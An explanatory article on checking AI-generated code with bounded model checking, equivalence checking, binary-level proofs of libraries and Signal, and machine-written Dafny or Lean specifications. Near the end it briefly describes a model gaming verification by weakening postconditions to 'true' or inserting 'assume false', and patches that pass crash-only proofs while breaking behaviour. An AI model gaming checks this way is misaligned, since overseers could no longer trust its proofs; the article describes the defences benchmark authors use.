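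## Checking generated code with bounded model checking and equivalence checking

Two automatic methods can check generated code that has no written specification. Bounded model checking checks whether any run up to a fixed length breaks the rules of the programming language, and equivalence checking compares the program with an older, trusted one.

### From a program to a formula

Binary search looks for a key in a sorted array by repeatedly checking the middle of the range that is left:

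```
lo = 0;  hi = n - 1;
while (lo <= hi) {
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2;
    if (a[mid] == key) return mid;
    if (a[mid] < key) lo = mid + 1;
    else hi = mid - 1;
}
```

To keep the numbers small, suppose that every integer has 8 bits, and so lies between −128 and 127, and that sums above 127 wrap around to negative numbers. The property to check is that $0 \le mid < n$ whenever the program reads `a[mid]`.

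The tool begins by unrolling the loop. It replaces the loop with $k$ copies of its body, each of which runs only if the loop condition still holds. It then puts the copies into single-assignment form, which gives a variable a new name each time its value changes. For two copies, leaving out the early return, this produces

$$mid_1 = (lo_0 + hi_0)/2$$
$$lo_1 = \begin{cases} mid_1 + 1 & \text{if } a[mid_1] < key\\ lo_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad hi_1 = \begin{cases} hi_0 & \text{if } a[mid_1] < key\\ mid_1 - 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$
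$$mid_2 = (lo_1 + hi_1)/2$$

The new names turn assignments into equations that can all hold at once. With a single name, `lo = 0` and `lo = mid + 1` would contradict each other.

Next, the tool represents each number by eight true/false variables and each addition by an adder circuit, as in the bit-precise encoding of quantized networks. Suppose it checks the midpoint line alone, with `lo` and `hi` both equal to 100, or 01100100 in binary. Their sum is 11001000. As an unsigned number this is 200, but in a signed number the first bit counts as −128, so the value is $-128 + 64 + 8 = -56$. Half of that is −28, so the program reads `a[-28]`, which lies before the start of the array.

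A solver then searches for a violation. Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, write the whole problem as

$$I(s_1)\ \land\ \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(s_i, s_{i+1})\ \land\ \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} \lnot\varphi(s_i)$$

where $I$ describes the starting states, $T$ one step of the program, and $\varphi$ the property. Any solution is a run of at most $k$ states that breaks the property.

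With one copy of the loop body, the binary search has no failing run, because `lo` is 0 and `hi` is at most 126, so their sum fits in a signed 8-bit integer. With two copies, the solver can find a failing run by choosing an array of 101 elements and a key larger than the middle element. The first pass sets `mid` to 50 and `lo` to 51. The second pass adds 51 and 100, the sum wraps from 151 to −105, and the index becomes −52. Computing the midpoint as `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` removes the bug.

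### What the bound leaves unproved

A tool that unrolled the faulty loop only once would report success, although the second pass can fail. To avoid this false result, the tool can add an unwinding assertion, which checks that the loop always finishes within the unrolled copies. The corrected search needs at most seven passes for 127 elements, so seven copies and this assertion prove the property for every run.

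Some loops run too many times to unroll fully. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) describes a program by the language model Gemma 3 that repeatedly subtracts a divisor from a number and counts the steps in a 32-bit integer. For large inputs, the loop runs more than two billion times and the counter overflows. The model checker ESBMC reported success after unrolling each loop ten times with the unwinding assertion switched off. When the researchers ran the program on its eight test cases, the counter overflowed in three.

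A method called k-induction can remove the bound. Bounded model checking first shows that the property holds in the first $k$ states. The solver then has to prove that any $k$ consecutive good states lead to another good one, wherever in the run they occur:

$$\varphi(s_1) \land \dots \land \varphi(s_k)\ \land\ \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} T(s_i, s_{i+1})\ \Rightarrow\ \varphi(s_{k+1})$$

For example, suppose a program has a current buffer and a spare one, both of size 64, and swaps them on every pass of an infinite loop. The property to prove is that the current buffer always has size 64. With $k = 1$ the proof fails, because the induction hypothesis allows a state where the spare buffer has size 0, and the next swap makes that buffer current. With $k = 2$ the proof succeeds, because if the property holds in two consecutive states, each buffer has been current and had size 64, so the property also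 holds in the next state.

Sometimes no practical $k$ is large enough and the proof needs a loop invariant. In the corrected binary search, the solver might start from a state where the array has 10 elements, `lo` is 7 and `hi` is 12. The current index is 9, which is valid, but the next one can be 11. Real runs never enter this state, because `hi` starts at $n - 1$ and never rises. The invariant $0 \le lo$ and $hi < n$ excludes this state, and the proof then needs only a single step. A person or tool has to find the invariant, but a wrong one can't cause a false proof as long as the solver also has to prove the invariant.

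ESBMC can do both bounded model checking and k-induction. The survey *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) traces the tool to 2009, when it shared its foundations with CBMC, an older bounded model checker that has no k-induction. For multithreaded programs, ESBMC also limits how often a run may switch between threads, so a successful check can depend on a second bound. The survey discloses that Cordeiro leads the tool's development.

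### The FormAI datasets

Tihanyi and colleagues were the first to apply ESBMC to generated code on a large scale. In 2023 they used GPT-3.5 to write 112,000 C programs that compile, for about $200. Each prompt combined one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "excited", and asked for at least 50 lines. They ran ESBMC with each loop unrolled once and a limit of 30 seconds per program.

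ESBMC checked 106,139 programs and found a violation in 57,389 (54 per cent). Tihanyi and colleagues give one combined figure, 48,749, for the programs that passed up to the bound and those that ESBMC could not decide. The successor dataset in *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024) has 331,000 programs from nine models. ESBMC found violations in 62 per cent of these and cleared only about 8 per cent, leaving roughly 30 per cent without a verdict.

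Of the 197,800 errors reported in FormAI, 88,049 came from careless handling of input. These were buffer overflows in `scanf` and `fscanf`, which read input and can write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Another 23,312 were arithmetic overflows. In one of the paper's examples, a program reads two numbers and prints their sum, and ESBMC reports a violation because 2,147,483,647 plus 1 doesn't fit into a 32-bit integer. The violation is real, but most programmers writing such an exercise would make the same mistake. Neither dataset includes human-written solutions to the same tasks, so neither is evidence that language models write worse code than people.

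### Measurements on newer models

Mahmud and colleagues filled this gap in July 2026. They collected 7,223 C++ programs from three open-weight models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder) and 1,695 human solutions to the same 851 programming-contest tasks. The human solutions come from a collection made in 2021, before AI coding assistants were common.

ESBMC at first failed to read 56 per cent of the programs, mostly because of a single line that includes a header file popular in contests. After three small edits that did not change the programs' behaviour, it failed to read 26 per cent. Another 34 per cent exceeded the 60-second limit. It decided only the remaining 40 per cent, finding violations in 23 per cent and reporting success for 17 per cent.

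Among the programs on which ESBMC reached a verdict, it found violations in 57 per cent of the generated ones and 60 per cent of the human-written ones. The figure for generated code is close to those from the FormAI datasets, which suggests that such rates reflect the tool's strictness more than any weakness specific to AI. The comparison between human and generated code is rough, though, because ESBMC reached a verdict on 59 per cent of the human-written programs but only about a third of those from Gemma and Qwen.

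The results were different when the researchers ran the programs. They compiled each program with sanitizers, which add checks for memory errors and overflows, and ran it on public test cases. The sanitizers reported errors in 9.3 per cent of the generated programs that compiled and 2.6 per cent of the human ones. After adjustment for the task and for how many tests each program passed, the odds of such an error were about twice as high for generated code. But among programs that passed all their tests, errors were less common in generated programs (14 of 764) than in human ones (27 of 748).

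Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, with only 120 flagged by both. ESBMC allows any input, including values the contest rules exclude, and most of the violations it found were integer overflows.

A counterexample from a model checker also needs checking. In one example, a program reads a number `n`, creates an array of `n` elements, and later computes `n - 1`. ESBMC reports an overflow when `n` is the smallest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648. But the standard C++ library raises an error instead of creating an array of that size, so the program never reaches the subtraction. ESBMC uses its own simplified models of the standard library, which probably explains the discrepancy. Tihanyi and colleagues describe a violation found by ESBMC as 100 per cent certain, but this is true only if its model of the program and library is accurate.

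Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, included some newer commercial models, such as GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their company's tool, COBALT, flagged 55.8 per cent of 3,500 answers to security-related prompts. Although the paper calls this formal verification, COBALT looks for suspicious patterns and gives the solver Z3 a formula about the pattern alone, not the whole program.

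A typical pattern is `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which requests memory for `n` integers of 4 bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, $n = 2^{30} + 1$ makes the product wrap around to 4, so the program gets room for one integer instead of about a billion. On an ordinary 64-bit computer, the same product doesn't wrap. The formula also leaves out any limit that the rest of the program places on `n`. The study reproduced six of seven selected findings by running the code, but that is too few to confirm the overall rate. Neither this study nor the one by Mahmud and colleagues tested the strongest models of 2026.

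### How strong the tools are

The yearly Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) measures what automatic tools can do when their developers configure them well. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports results on 36,402 problems about C programs. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. Tools gained two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported violation, but lost 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. For many problems, the tool also had to supply evidence that a second tool could confirm.

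| Category | Problems | Winner | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program never reaches a forbidden point | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 56% | 2 | 0 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 92% | 0 | 2 |
| No integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| Programs with several threads | 3,124 | Deagle | 80% | 1 | 3 |
| The program always stops | 2,146 | PROTON | 83% | 1 | 0 |
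| Larger software, such as device drivers | 4,394 | Mopsa | 44% | 0 | 0 |

The overall winner, UAutomizer, solved 45 per cent of all problems, with seven false alarms and three wrong proofs. CPAchecker solved 59 per cent but came second because the categories have similar weight and proofs earn more points than violations.

ESBMC came second in the first category and gave no wrong answers. Detailed results from SV-COMP (2026) give some indication of how much k-induction contributes. One group of 6,789 problems contains only programs that satisfy their property, so a tool can earn points only by proving that the property holds. ESBMC with k-induction earned 8,718 of a possible 13,578 points, and CBMC earned 346. The organisers ran CBMC without support from its developers, which may explain part of the gap.

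These success rates are much higher than ESBMC's on the contest programs, but they probably overstate how well the tools would do on freshly generated code. The problems are public, so developers can run their tools on them and fix bugs before the final evaluation. The problems also come in a form the tools can read, with the property to be checked already written down.

### Comparing a program with a trusted original

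When a language model has optimised or translated an existing program, the original supplies the right answer for every input. An equivalence checker gives both programs the same input $x$ and joins their formulas:

$$\text{permitted}(x)\ \land\ y = \text{old}(x)\ \land\ y' = \text{new}(x)\ \land\ y \ne y'$$

If no solution exists, the programs agree on every permitted input, up to the bound on their loops.

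The two midpoint formulas show why equality can be the wrong requirement. The original computes `(lo + hi) / 2` and the new version computes `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`, with $0 \le lo \le hi$. In signed 8-bit arithmetic with wraparound, the solver finds that for `lo = hi = 100` the original returns −28 and the new version returns 100. The new version is better, but it fails a check for equality with the original.

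In C, an overflow of signed integers is undefined behaviour, which means that the language standard places no requirement on what the program does. (C widens 8-bit numbers before adding them, so the overflow there needs larger values.) Where the original overflows, nobody could rely on its result, so the new version may return anything. On all other permitted inputs the two agree. The new version is therefore a refinement of the original. For every permitted input $x$,

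$$\text{undefined}_{\text{old}}(x)\ \lor\ \big(\lnot\,\text{undefined}_{\text{new}}(x)\ \land\ \text{results}_{\text{new}}(x) \subseteq \text{results}_{\text{old}}(x)\big)$$

Refinement works in one direction only. Replacing the new formula by the old one would introduce undefined behaviour on inputs that previously worked.

The definition uses sets of results because a program may allow more than one result. In LLVM, a widely used system for building compilers, a variable can have an undefined value that may differ each time the program reads it. If $x$ is such a value, $2x$ is always even, but $x + x$ can equal 7 because the program may read $x$ as 3 the first time and 4 the second. A compiler may therefore replace $x + x$ with $2x$, but not $2x$ with $x + x$.

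Alive2, which Lopes, Lee and colleagues presented in 2021, checks refinement for LLVM. It takes a function before and after an optimisation, unrolls the loops in both, and uses Z3 to search for an input on which the optimised version does something the original does not allow. Researchers call this translation validation because it checks each compiler output instead of proving the compiler correct. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests and found 47 new bugs, 28 of which developers had fixed by the time of publication. Alive2 works on LLVM's intermediate code, so it would not detect a mistake in the final translation to machine code.

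### Optimised and translated code

The same check works if a language model replaces the compiler. *LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite loops so that they process several array elements at once. For example, a loop might set `a[i] = b[i] + 1` for each `i`. Handling eight elements at a time normally gives the same result. But if `a` starts one element after `b` in memory, each step of the original loop changes the value that the next step reads, and the rewritten loop misses those changes. Tests with two separate arrays would not reveal the difference.

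The researchers tested each rewritten loop, then compared it with the original in Alive2. The rewritten loops ran 1.1 to 9.4 times as fast as the output of leading compilers, and Alive2 verified 38.2 per cent of the rewrites on a standard set of loops. A rewrite also counts as unverified if the solver runs out of time, so the others are not necessarily wrong.

Checking a translation from C to Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, is harder because the two languages follow different rules. For example, reading outside an array is undefined in C, whereas Rust stops the program with an error. *VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) avoids comparing across languages. It compiles the original program to WebAssembly, a simple low-level format, and mechanically converts that into Rust. The result is almost unreadable but should behave like the original. A language model separately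 writes a readable Rust version, and tools for Rust compare the two Rust versions. If the comparison fails, the model tries again.

The researchers used 1,394 short programs written in C, C++ and Go. With this method, the share of Claude 2's translations that passed randomised tests rose from 31 to 54 per cent, and the share that passed bounded model checking rose from 1 to 42 per cent. Both studies used language models from 2023, so newer ones would probably produce more correct candidates, but the solver's limits on loops and running time would remain.

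All these proofs assume that the original was right. The midpoint bug sat in Java's standard library for about nine years, until 2006. Java defines overflow as wraparound, so the faulty search has defined behavior on every input, and an equivalence checker would have accepted a faithful copy of the bug and rejected the repaired version. If the original were in C, where signed overflow is undefined, the checker would accept the repair. But it would also accept a new version that crashes wherever the old one overflowed, even if users relied on what the old one did in those cases.

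## Proofs about compiled code when the source is missing or not trusted

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler and supporting software are also correct. For example, *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes) describes fuzzing a verified implementation of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

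A proof about the binary covers the instructions the processor runs. It is also the only option for someone who doesn't have the source.

### A proof about six instructions

The verifier needs an instruction-set model, which defines exactly what every instruction does. The model treats the computer's state as one mathematical object $s$. The state consists of the memory, the registers (a few dozen storage slots inside the processor) and the program counter, which contains the address of the next instruction. A function $\text{step}(s)$ gives the state after that instruction has run.

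The official model of RISC-V, an open instruction set, is written in the Sail language. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes how researchers at Oxford and Cambridge used this model to check the design of a small processor. They proved that, for any stream of instructions, the processor performs the same memory operations as the model. Few processors have such a proof, so verifiers usually have to assume that the chip matches the model.

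Suppose a function returns entry $i$ of an array of bytes, or 0 if $i$ is out of range. A compiler for 64-bit RISC-V might produce these instructions:

```
lookup:  bgeu a1, a2, fail
         add  a0, a0, a1
         lbu  a0, 0(a0)
         ret
fail:    li   a0, 0
         ret
```

At the start, register `a0` contains the array's address $b$, `a1` the index $i$, and `a2` the length $n$. The instruction `bgeu` jumps to `fail` if `a1` is at least as large as `a2`. Otherwise `add` computes the address of the entry, `lbu` loads one byte from it, and `ret` returns to the caller. The proof must show that `lbu` reads only bytes in the array.

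1. The verifier decodes the file. In hexadecimal, the `add` instruction is the number 00b50533, and the model defines what that number does.
2. It recovers the control flow by dividing the code into blocks that always run from beginning to end. Here the blocks are the branch, the three instructions after it, and the two instructions at `fail`.
3. A person or a tool attaches assertions about registers and memory to the blocks. At the start of the function, the assertion is that the program may read the $n$ bytes from $b$ onwards and that $b + n \le 2^{64}$. After the branch, $i < n$ also holds.
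4. The verifier proves each block. The `add` instruction computes $b + i$ and wraps around at $2^{64}$. Because $i < n$ and $b + n \le 2^{64}$, the sum can't wrap, so the address lies between $b$ and $b + n - 1$. The block at `fail` doesn't read memory at all.
5. The verifier combines the results. It checks that each block establishes the assertion at the start of the next one, and that every caller establishes the assertion at the start of the function.

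A loop also needs an invariant at its first instruction, as it would in source code.

Control flow is harder to recover when an instruction computes its target. For example, `ret` jumps to the address in register `ra`, so the verifier has to prove that `ra` still holds the correct return address. This function never changes `ra`, but many functions save it in memory, where an overflowing array can overwrite it. Attackers have long used such overflows to take control of programs. If a tool misses a possible jump, the proof should fail rather than give a false result, because under the instruction model the program reaches an address that no assertion covers.

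Tools often translate machine code into a simpler form before they try to prove anything about it. This is called lifting. The lifted version of the example is

$$\text{lookup}(b, i, n) = \begin{cases} \text{mem}[b+i] & \text{if } i < n\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Some lifters also produce a proof that this formula matches the instruction model, so nobody has to trust the lifter.

Changing a single bit turns `bgeu` into `bge`, which compares the numbers as signed. An index of −1 then passes the check because −1 is less than $n$, and the function reads the byte just before the array. The proof fails at step 4, but a real processor may run the program without an error because that byte may belong to another variable. The instruction-set model contains only numbered bytes, not arrays, so the assertions have to define where each array begins and ends.

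### The seL4 kernel

The best-known early proof of this kind concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers had already proved that its C code matches a formal specification. This earlier proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). It assumed that the compiler, gcc, translated the C correctly.

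Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, removed this assumption. They turned the kernel's machine code into mathematical functions using an ARM instruction-set model and a decompiler that Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen had built. SMT solvers then proved that these functions refine the C code, in the same sense of refinement that Alive2 uses for compiler optimisations. Since the C code refines the specification, the binary does too.

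Sewell and Myreen (2013) point out in *Translation Validation for seL4* that the check also protects against a wrong definition of C. If the researchers had defined signed overflow as wraparound, they could have proved that `x + 1 > x` is false for the largest integer. But gcc may assume that signed overflow never happens and treat the comparison as always true. The proof would then be valid under the researchers' definition but wrong about the binary, and comparing the C code under that definition with the binary would reveal the conflict.

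Sewell and colleagues used unmodified gcc. At optimisation level 1, their method handled every function in the original C proof, and at level 2 it handled most of the kernel. They left out the kernel's assembly routines and the memory accesses that control hardware, which the C proof had also omitted.

The result depended on highly optimised SMT solvers, which can have bugs. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) therefore presents proof rules for repeating the check in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The research group Trustworthy Systems reports that it later built a version of the method for 64-bit RISC-V.

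This approach requires the source code. Showing that the program does what it should also requires a proof about that source. Most software has no such proof, so the property to be proved has to come from elsewhere.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic's study of 123 open-source libraries, which it published with the verification company Theorem in October 2026, took its properties from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test includes a short piece of code, called a harness, that passes generated bytes to a library. For the `lookup` function, the harness could be

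```
int test_one_input(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size < 1) return 0;
    lookup(data + 1, data[0], size - 1);
    return 0;
}
```

It uses the first byte as the index and the remaining bytes as the array. If the input is 5, 97, 98, 99, the index is 5 but the array has only three entries, so `lookup` returns 0.

The corresponding theorem covers every input up to a chosen size. In simplified form, it is

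$$\forall\, \text{size} \le L,\ \ \forall\, \text{data},\ \ \forall s \in \text{Start}(\text{data}, \text{size}),\ \ \forall k \ge 0:\quad \text{step}^k(s) \notin \text{Bad}$$

Start is the set of all machine states in which the program is in memory, the input is in place and the harness is about to run. Bad is the set of states in which the program has crashed or is about to access memory it is not allowed to use. $L$ is the largest input size considered, and $\text{step}^k$ means executing $k$ instructions in a row.

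The proof can reuse the result about `lookup`. When the harness calls the function, $b$ is the address of the second input byte and $n$ is size − 1. Those $n$ bytes are all part of the input, so the program may read them. The assertion at the start of `lookup` therefore holds for every input, and the function never reads outside the array.

The theorem covers only what the harness can do. Its index is an unsigned byte, which always lies between 0 and 255, so the theorem would still hold for the faulty version with `bge`, even though that version would read outside the array if another program passed it −1. The theorem also holds for a program that runs forever without touching forbidden memory.

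### Results for 123 libraries

According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, which relays a report by Interesting Engineering, Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 libraries don't crash under stated conditions. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for continuously fuzzing open-source software. The proofs are about RISC-V machine code, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

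The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) come to about 750,000 lines per entry point, almost four times the length of the original seL4 proof. No person could review so much text, so the method depends on the automatic checker.

The work also uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs. RBC-Ukraine describes several:

- In one decompression routine, a counter could fall below its minimum and cause a write outside the permitted memory. If an unsigned 32-bit counter of the remaining space is 0, for example, subtracting 1 gives 4,294,967,295, and the program then behaves as if it had plenty of room.
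- A bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers usually limit both, so they would have been unlikely to find it.
- One program could read outside the permitted range after a particular sequence of operations on file descriptors, the numbers that identify open files.
- The widely used XML parser libexpat contained a vulnerability.
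- A logic error let a program get around a restriction on loading files.

Proving that a program doesn't crash wouldn't normally expose the last bug, since a program can load a forbidden file without crashing. Either that harness checked for more than crashes, or Claude noticed the problem while working on the code.

Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired software. Those proofs don't cover older copies that people are still running.

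The proofs apply only to single-threaded, statically linked RISC-V programs running in a model of Linux. A single-threaded program does one thing at a time, so the proofs don't cover errors that occur when two threads change the same data. A statically linked program's file contains all the library code it needs. Many other programs load shared libraries when they start, and an update to one of those could replace code that the proof covered. The model describes how Linux responds to requests, such as a request to read a file, and the theorem may not apply if the real system responds differently.

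Most phones and personal computers use ARM or Intel-compatible processors, so they run different machine code from the code in the proofs. A proof about the RISC-V build is good evidence about the source, because most memory errors would appear in the ARM build too. But it can't rule out a compiler error that affects only the ARM build.

The sample is also small compared with the number of available fuzz tests. In a separate security test, Anthropic used roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz repositories with about 7,000 entry points. If those figures are representative of the whole collection, the proofs cover about an eighth of the projects and 3 per cent of the entry points.

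RBC-Ukraine doesn't give the study's cost, but reports that Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to reduce it considerably. As a rough comparison, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that AI agents can verify cryptographic source code for a few dollars per line of Rust, with large differences between algorithms and models. At that rate, verifying a 10,000-line library would cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. Those proofs cover stronger properties than the absence of crashes, but they don't cover the compiler.

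### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that it used to verify part of Signal's encryption. The agents worked on a compiled version of libsignal, the library that implements the Signal protocol, built for Linux on 64-bit ARM (AArch64).

A program can run without crashing and still send every secret key to an attacker, so the researchers needed properties about what an attacker can learn. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, these properties concern confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain kinds of compromise. They cover PQXDH, which establishes a shared secret between two people even if one is offline, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation.

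In a simplified ratchet, each key comes from the one before:

$$k_{t+1} = H(k_t)$$

If $H$ is hard to invert and the phone deletes old keys, a thief who copies $k_5$ can compute $k_6$ but not $k_4$, so earlier messages stay secret. If the two phones later mix a fresh secret $r$ into a key, for example $k_8 = H(k_7, r)$, a thief who no longer has access to the phone can't compute $k_8$ or any key after it.

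Such properties can depend on details visible only in the compiled code. For example, an optimising compiler may remove a line that overwrites an old key with zeros, because the program never reads that memory again. The source would still appear to erase the key.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how the project worked:

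1. The researchers defined the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications or proofs.
2. The agents wrote Lean definitions of AArch64 instructions, registers, memory, system calls and Linux processes.
3. Researchers and agents wrote specifications for Signal's cryptography. This stage produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean, which cover the reasoning behind the protocol.
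4. The agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to connect the binary's instructions to the definitions from step 2.
5. The agents audited the work and flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to check.

ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the process took four weeks and that human experts reviewed every specification. DeepMind had some help because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the project cost, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*.

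Libnanews, a secondary source, puts the specifications and the description of the machine at about 26,000 lines, or 0.4 per cent of the roughly 6.5 million lines of Lean. People have to trust these lines because Lean can't establish that they describe the right properties or the real processor. It isn't clear how these lines relate to the material that the agents flagged. If "codebase" means all the Lean code, 1 per cent is about 65,000 lines, so people would also have checked material outside those 26,000 lines.

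The proof doesn't cover everything Signal's security depends on. According to Libnanews, contracts and assumptions stand in for the low-level cryptographic components. For instance, a contract may state that an encryption routine computes the right function, and an assumption may be that nobody can recover a message without the key. If a routine breaks its contract, the application can be insecure even though every step of the proof is correct. PQXDH's confidentiality is meant to withstand quantum computers, but its mutual authentication still depends on a classical assumption.

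The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. To test whether their specifications were strong enough to detect a real one, they put two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports only that the code could not pass verification while the bugs were present. That is weaker evidence than a proof of insecurity, because a failed attempt might only mean that the agents couldn't find a proof.

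The test shows that the specifications were strict enough to exclude these two bugs. But the researchers knew about both in advance, and two examples are too few to estimate how many unknown bugs the specifications would miss.

Someone could also add code elsewhere in the Signal app that copies messages before encryption. Tom's Hardware points out that the proof probably wouldn't reveal this.

### Stronger properties need more human work

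| | seL4 validation | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled code | One kernel for ARM | 123 libraries for RISC-V | One library for AArch64 |
| Property | The binary refines the C code | 239 entry points don't crash | Confidentiality, authentication and protection after some compromises |
| Source of the property | The kernel's C code, which already had a proof | Existing fuzz tests | New specifications by people and AI models |
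| Proof | Mostly by SMT solvers | By Claude, checked by Rocq | By Gemini agents, checked by Lean |
| Main human work | Building the method and the earlier C proof | Writing the original fuzz tests | Reviewing every specification and the flagged code |
| Not covered | Assembly routines and hardware access | Several threads, shared libraries and the real Linux system | Low-level cryptographic components and the rest of the app |

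AlphaProof Code proved much stronger properties, but about only one library. Anthropic and Theorem's method covered many more libraries because "don't crash" means roughly the same thing for an image decoder and an XML parser, and people had already written the harnesses. A confidentiality specification for Signal is useless for an image decoder, so proving such properties requires new expert work for each system.

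DeepMind's paper concludes that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. Xataka reports that one of them, Swarat Chaudhuri, told Wired he doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, and that he compared letting it do both to writing one's own exam and then taking it.

AI can also reduce the human work in proofs that aren't fully automated. Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a blockchain programming language, in 27 working days with Claude, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI (Lean FRO, 2026). Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still required human insight.

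### What applies to generated code

People wrote most of the code in these projects, but the proof method doesn't depend on who wrote a program. If a language model writes a C function that compiles to the six instructions above, the same proof applies.

Finding a property to prove is a bigger obstacle. Developers had written the OSS-Fuzz harnesses before Claude began, and Signal had a published protocol and earlier proofs. A new program written by an AI agent may have none of these. The agent can also write a harness, but if it was wrong about which inputs the program must accept, the harness may omit the same inputs that the code fails to handle.

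The success rate may also differ. Fuzzers had already tested the 123 libraries, often for years, and developers had fixed many of their bugs. New code is likely to contain more violations, which someone must repair before a proof can succeed. But an agent can rewrite its own program to make the proof easier, which the maintainers of an established library may not accept.

Neither of the 2026 projects shows how well the method works when the source is missing. The libraries and libsignal are open source, so the AI agents could have used the source to find array boundaries or suitable loop invariants. With a stripped binary from an unknown vendor, a tool would have to recover this information from the instructions. For generated code whose source is available, a source-level proof will usually take less work. Verifying the binary is worthwhile mainly when a compiler error would be dangerous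 or when the user needs a guarantee about a particular file.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that AI should prove its code correct instead of leaving people to review it, and says he would then prefer generated code to handwritten code. The repairs in the Anthropic and Theorem study are the closest example here, because Claude wrote both the new code and its proof. But those proofs mainly concern crashes, so patches that break a program's normal behaviour, like some in the Northwestern University experiment, could also pass. If a repair to `lookup` deleted everything except the last two instructions, the function would return 0 for every index, and a verifier could easily prove that it never reads outside the array.

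## Whether a machine-written specification captures the requirement

A specification must also require `lookup` to return the right entry, or it won't rule out a version that returns 0 for every index. Language models can now write such specifications, along with the code and the proof. But a verifier checks the code only against the specification, so it can't detect when the specification differs from what the user asked for.

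### Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants

This Dafny method returns the largest number in an array:

```
method FindMax(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= k <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
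    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && a[i] == m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which every caller must meet. The `ensures` lines are the postconditions that no entry is larger than `m` and that `m` is one of the entries. The loop invariants apply the same two conditions to the first `k` entries. Dafny checks that the invariants hold before the loop starts and that every pass preserves them. When the loop ends, `k` equals the length of the array, so the invariants imply the postconditions. Dafny analyzes the loop only through its invariants, so if the programmer leaves out the last one, Dafny rejects the method even though the code is correct.

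Verus adds the same annotations to Rust. Its specifications use ordinary mathematical integers, but the program uses Rust's fixed-width ones, so the proof must also rule out overflow. In Lean, the specification is usually a separate theorem about the function. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, give an example in both languages, for a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits:

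$$\text{valid}(v) \land \text{valid}(w)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{valid}(\text{add}(v,w))\ \land\ \text{value}(\text{add}(v,w)) = \text{value}(v) + \text{value}(w)$$

Here "valid" means every digit is 0 or 1. The left side is the precondition and the right side is the postcondition. Lean programs often use recursion instead of loops, and a proof by induction then replaces the loop invariant.

A language model that annotates existing code receives the program with its preconditions and postconditions, then adds invariants and intermediate assertions. If verification fails, the verifier returns error messages and the model tries again. The model must not be able to change the postconditions to `true` or insert `assume false`, which makes everything after it provable. Bursuc and colleagues therefore block edits to the specification and search the output for such shortcuts.

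Models have become good at this task. On DafnyBench, a collection of 782 Dafny programs, the best success rate rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent with Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. For almost 97 per cent of the programs, at least one of the models that Bursuc and colleagues tried succeeded.

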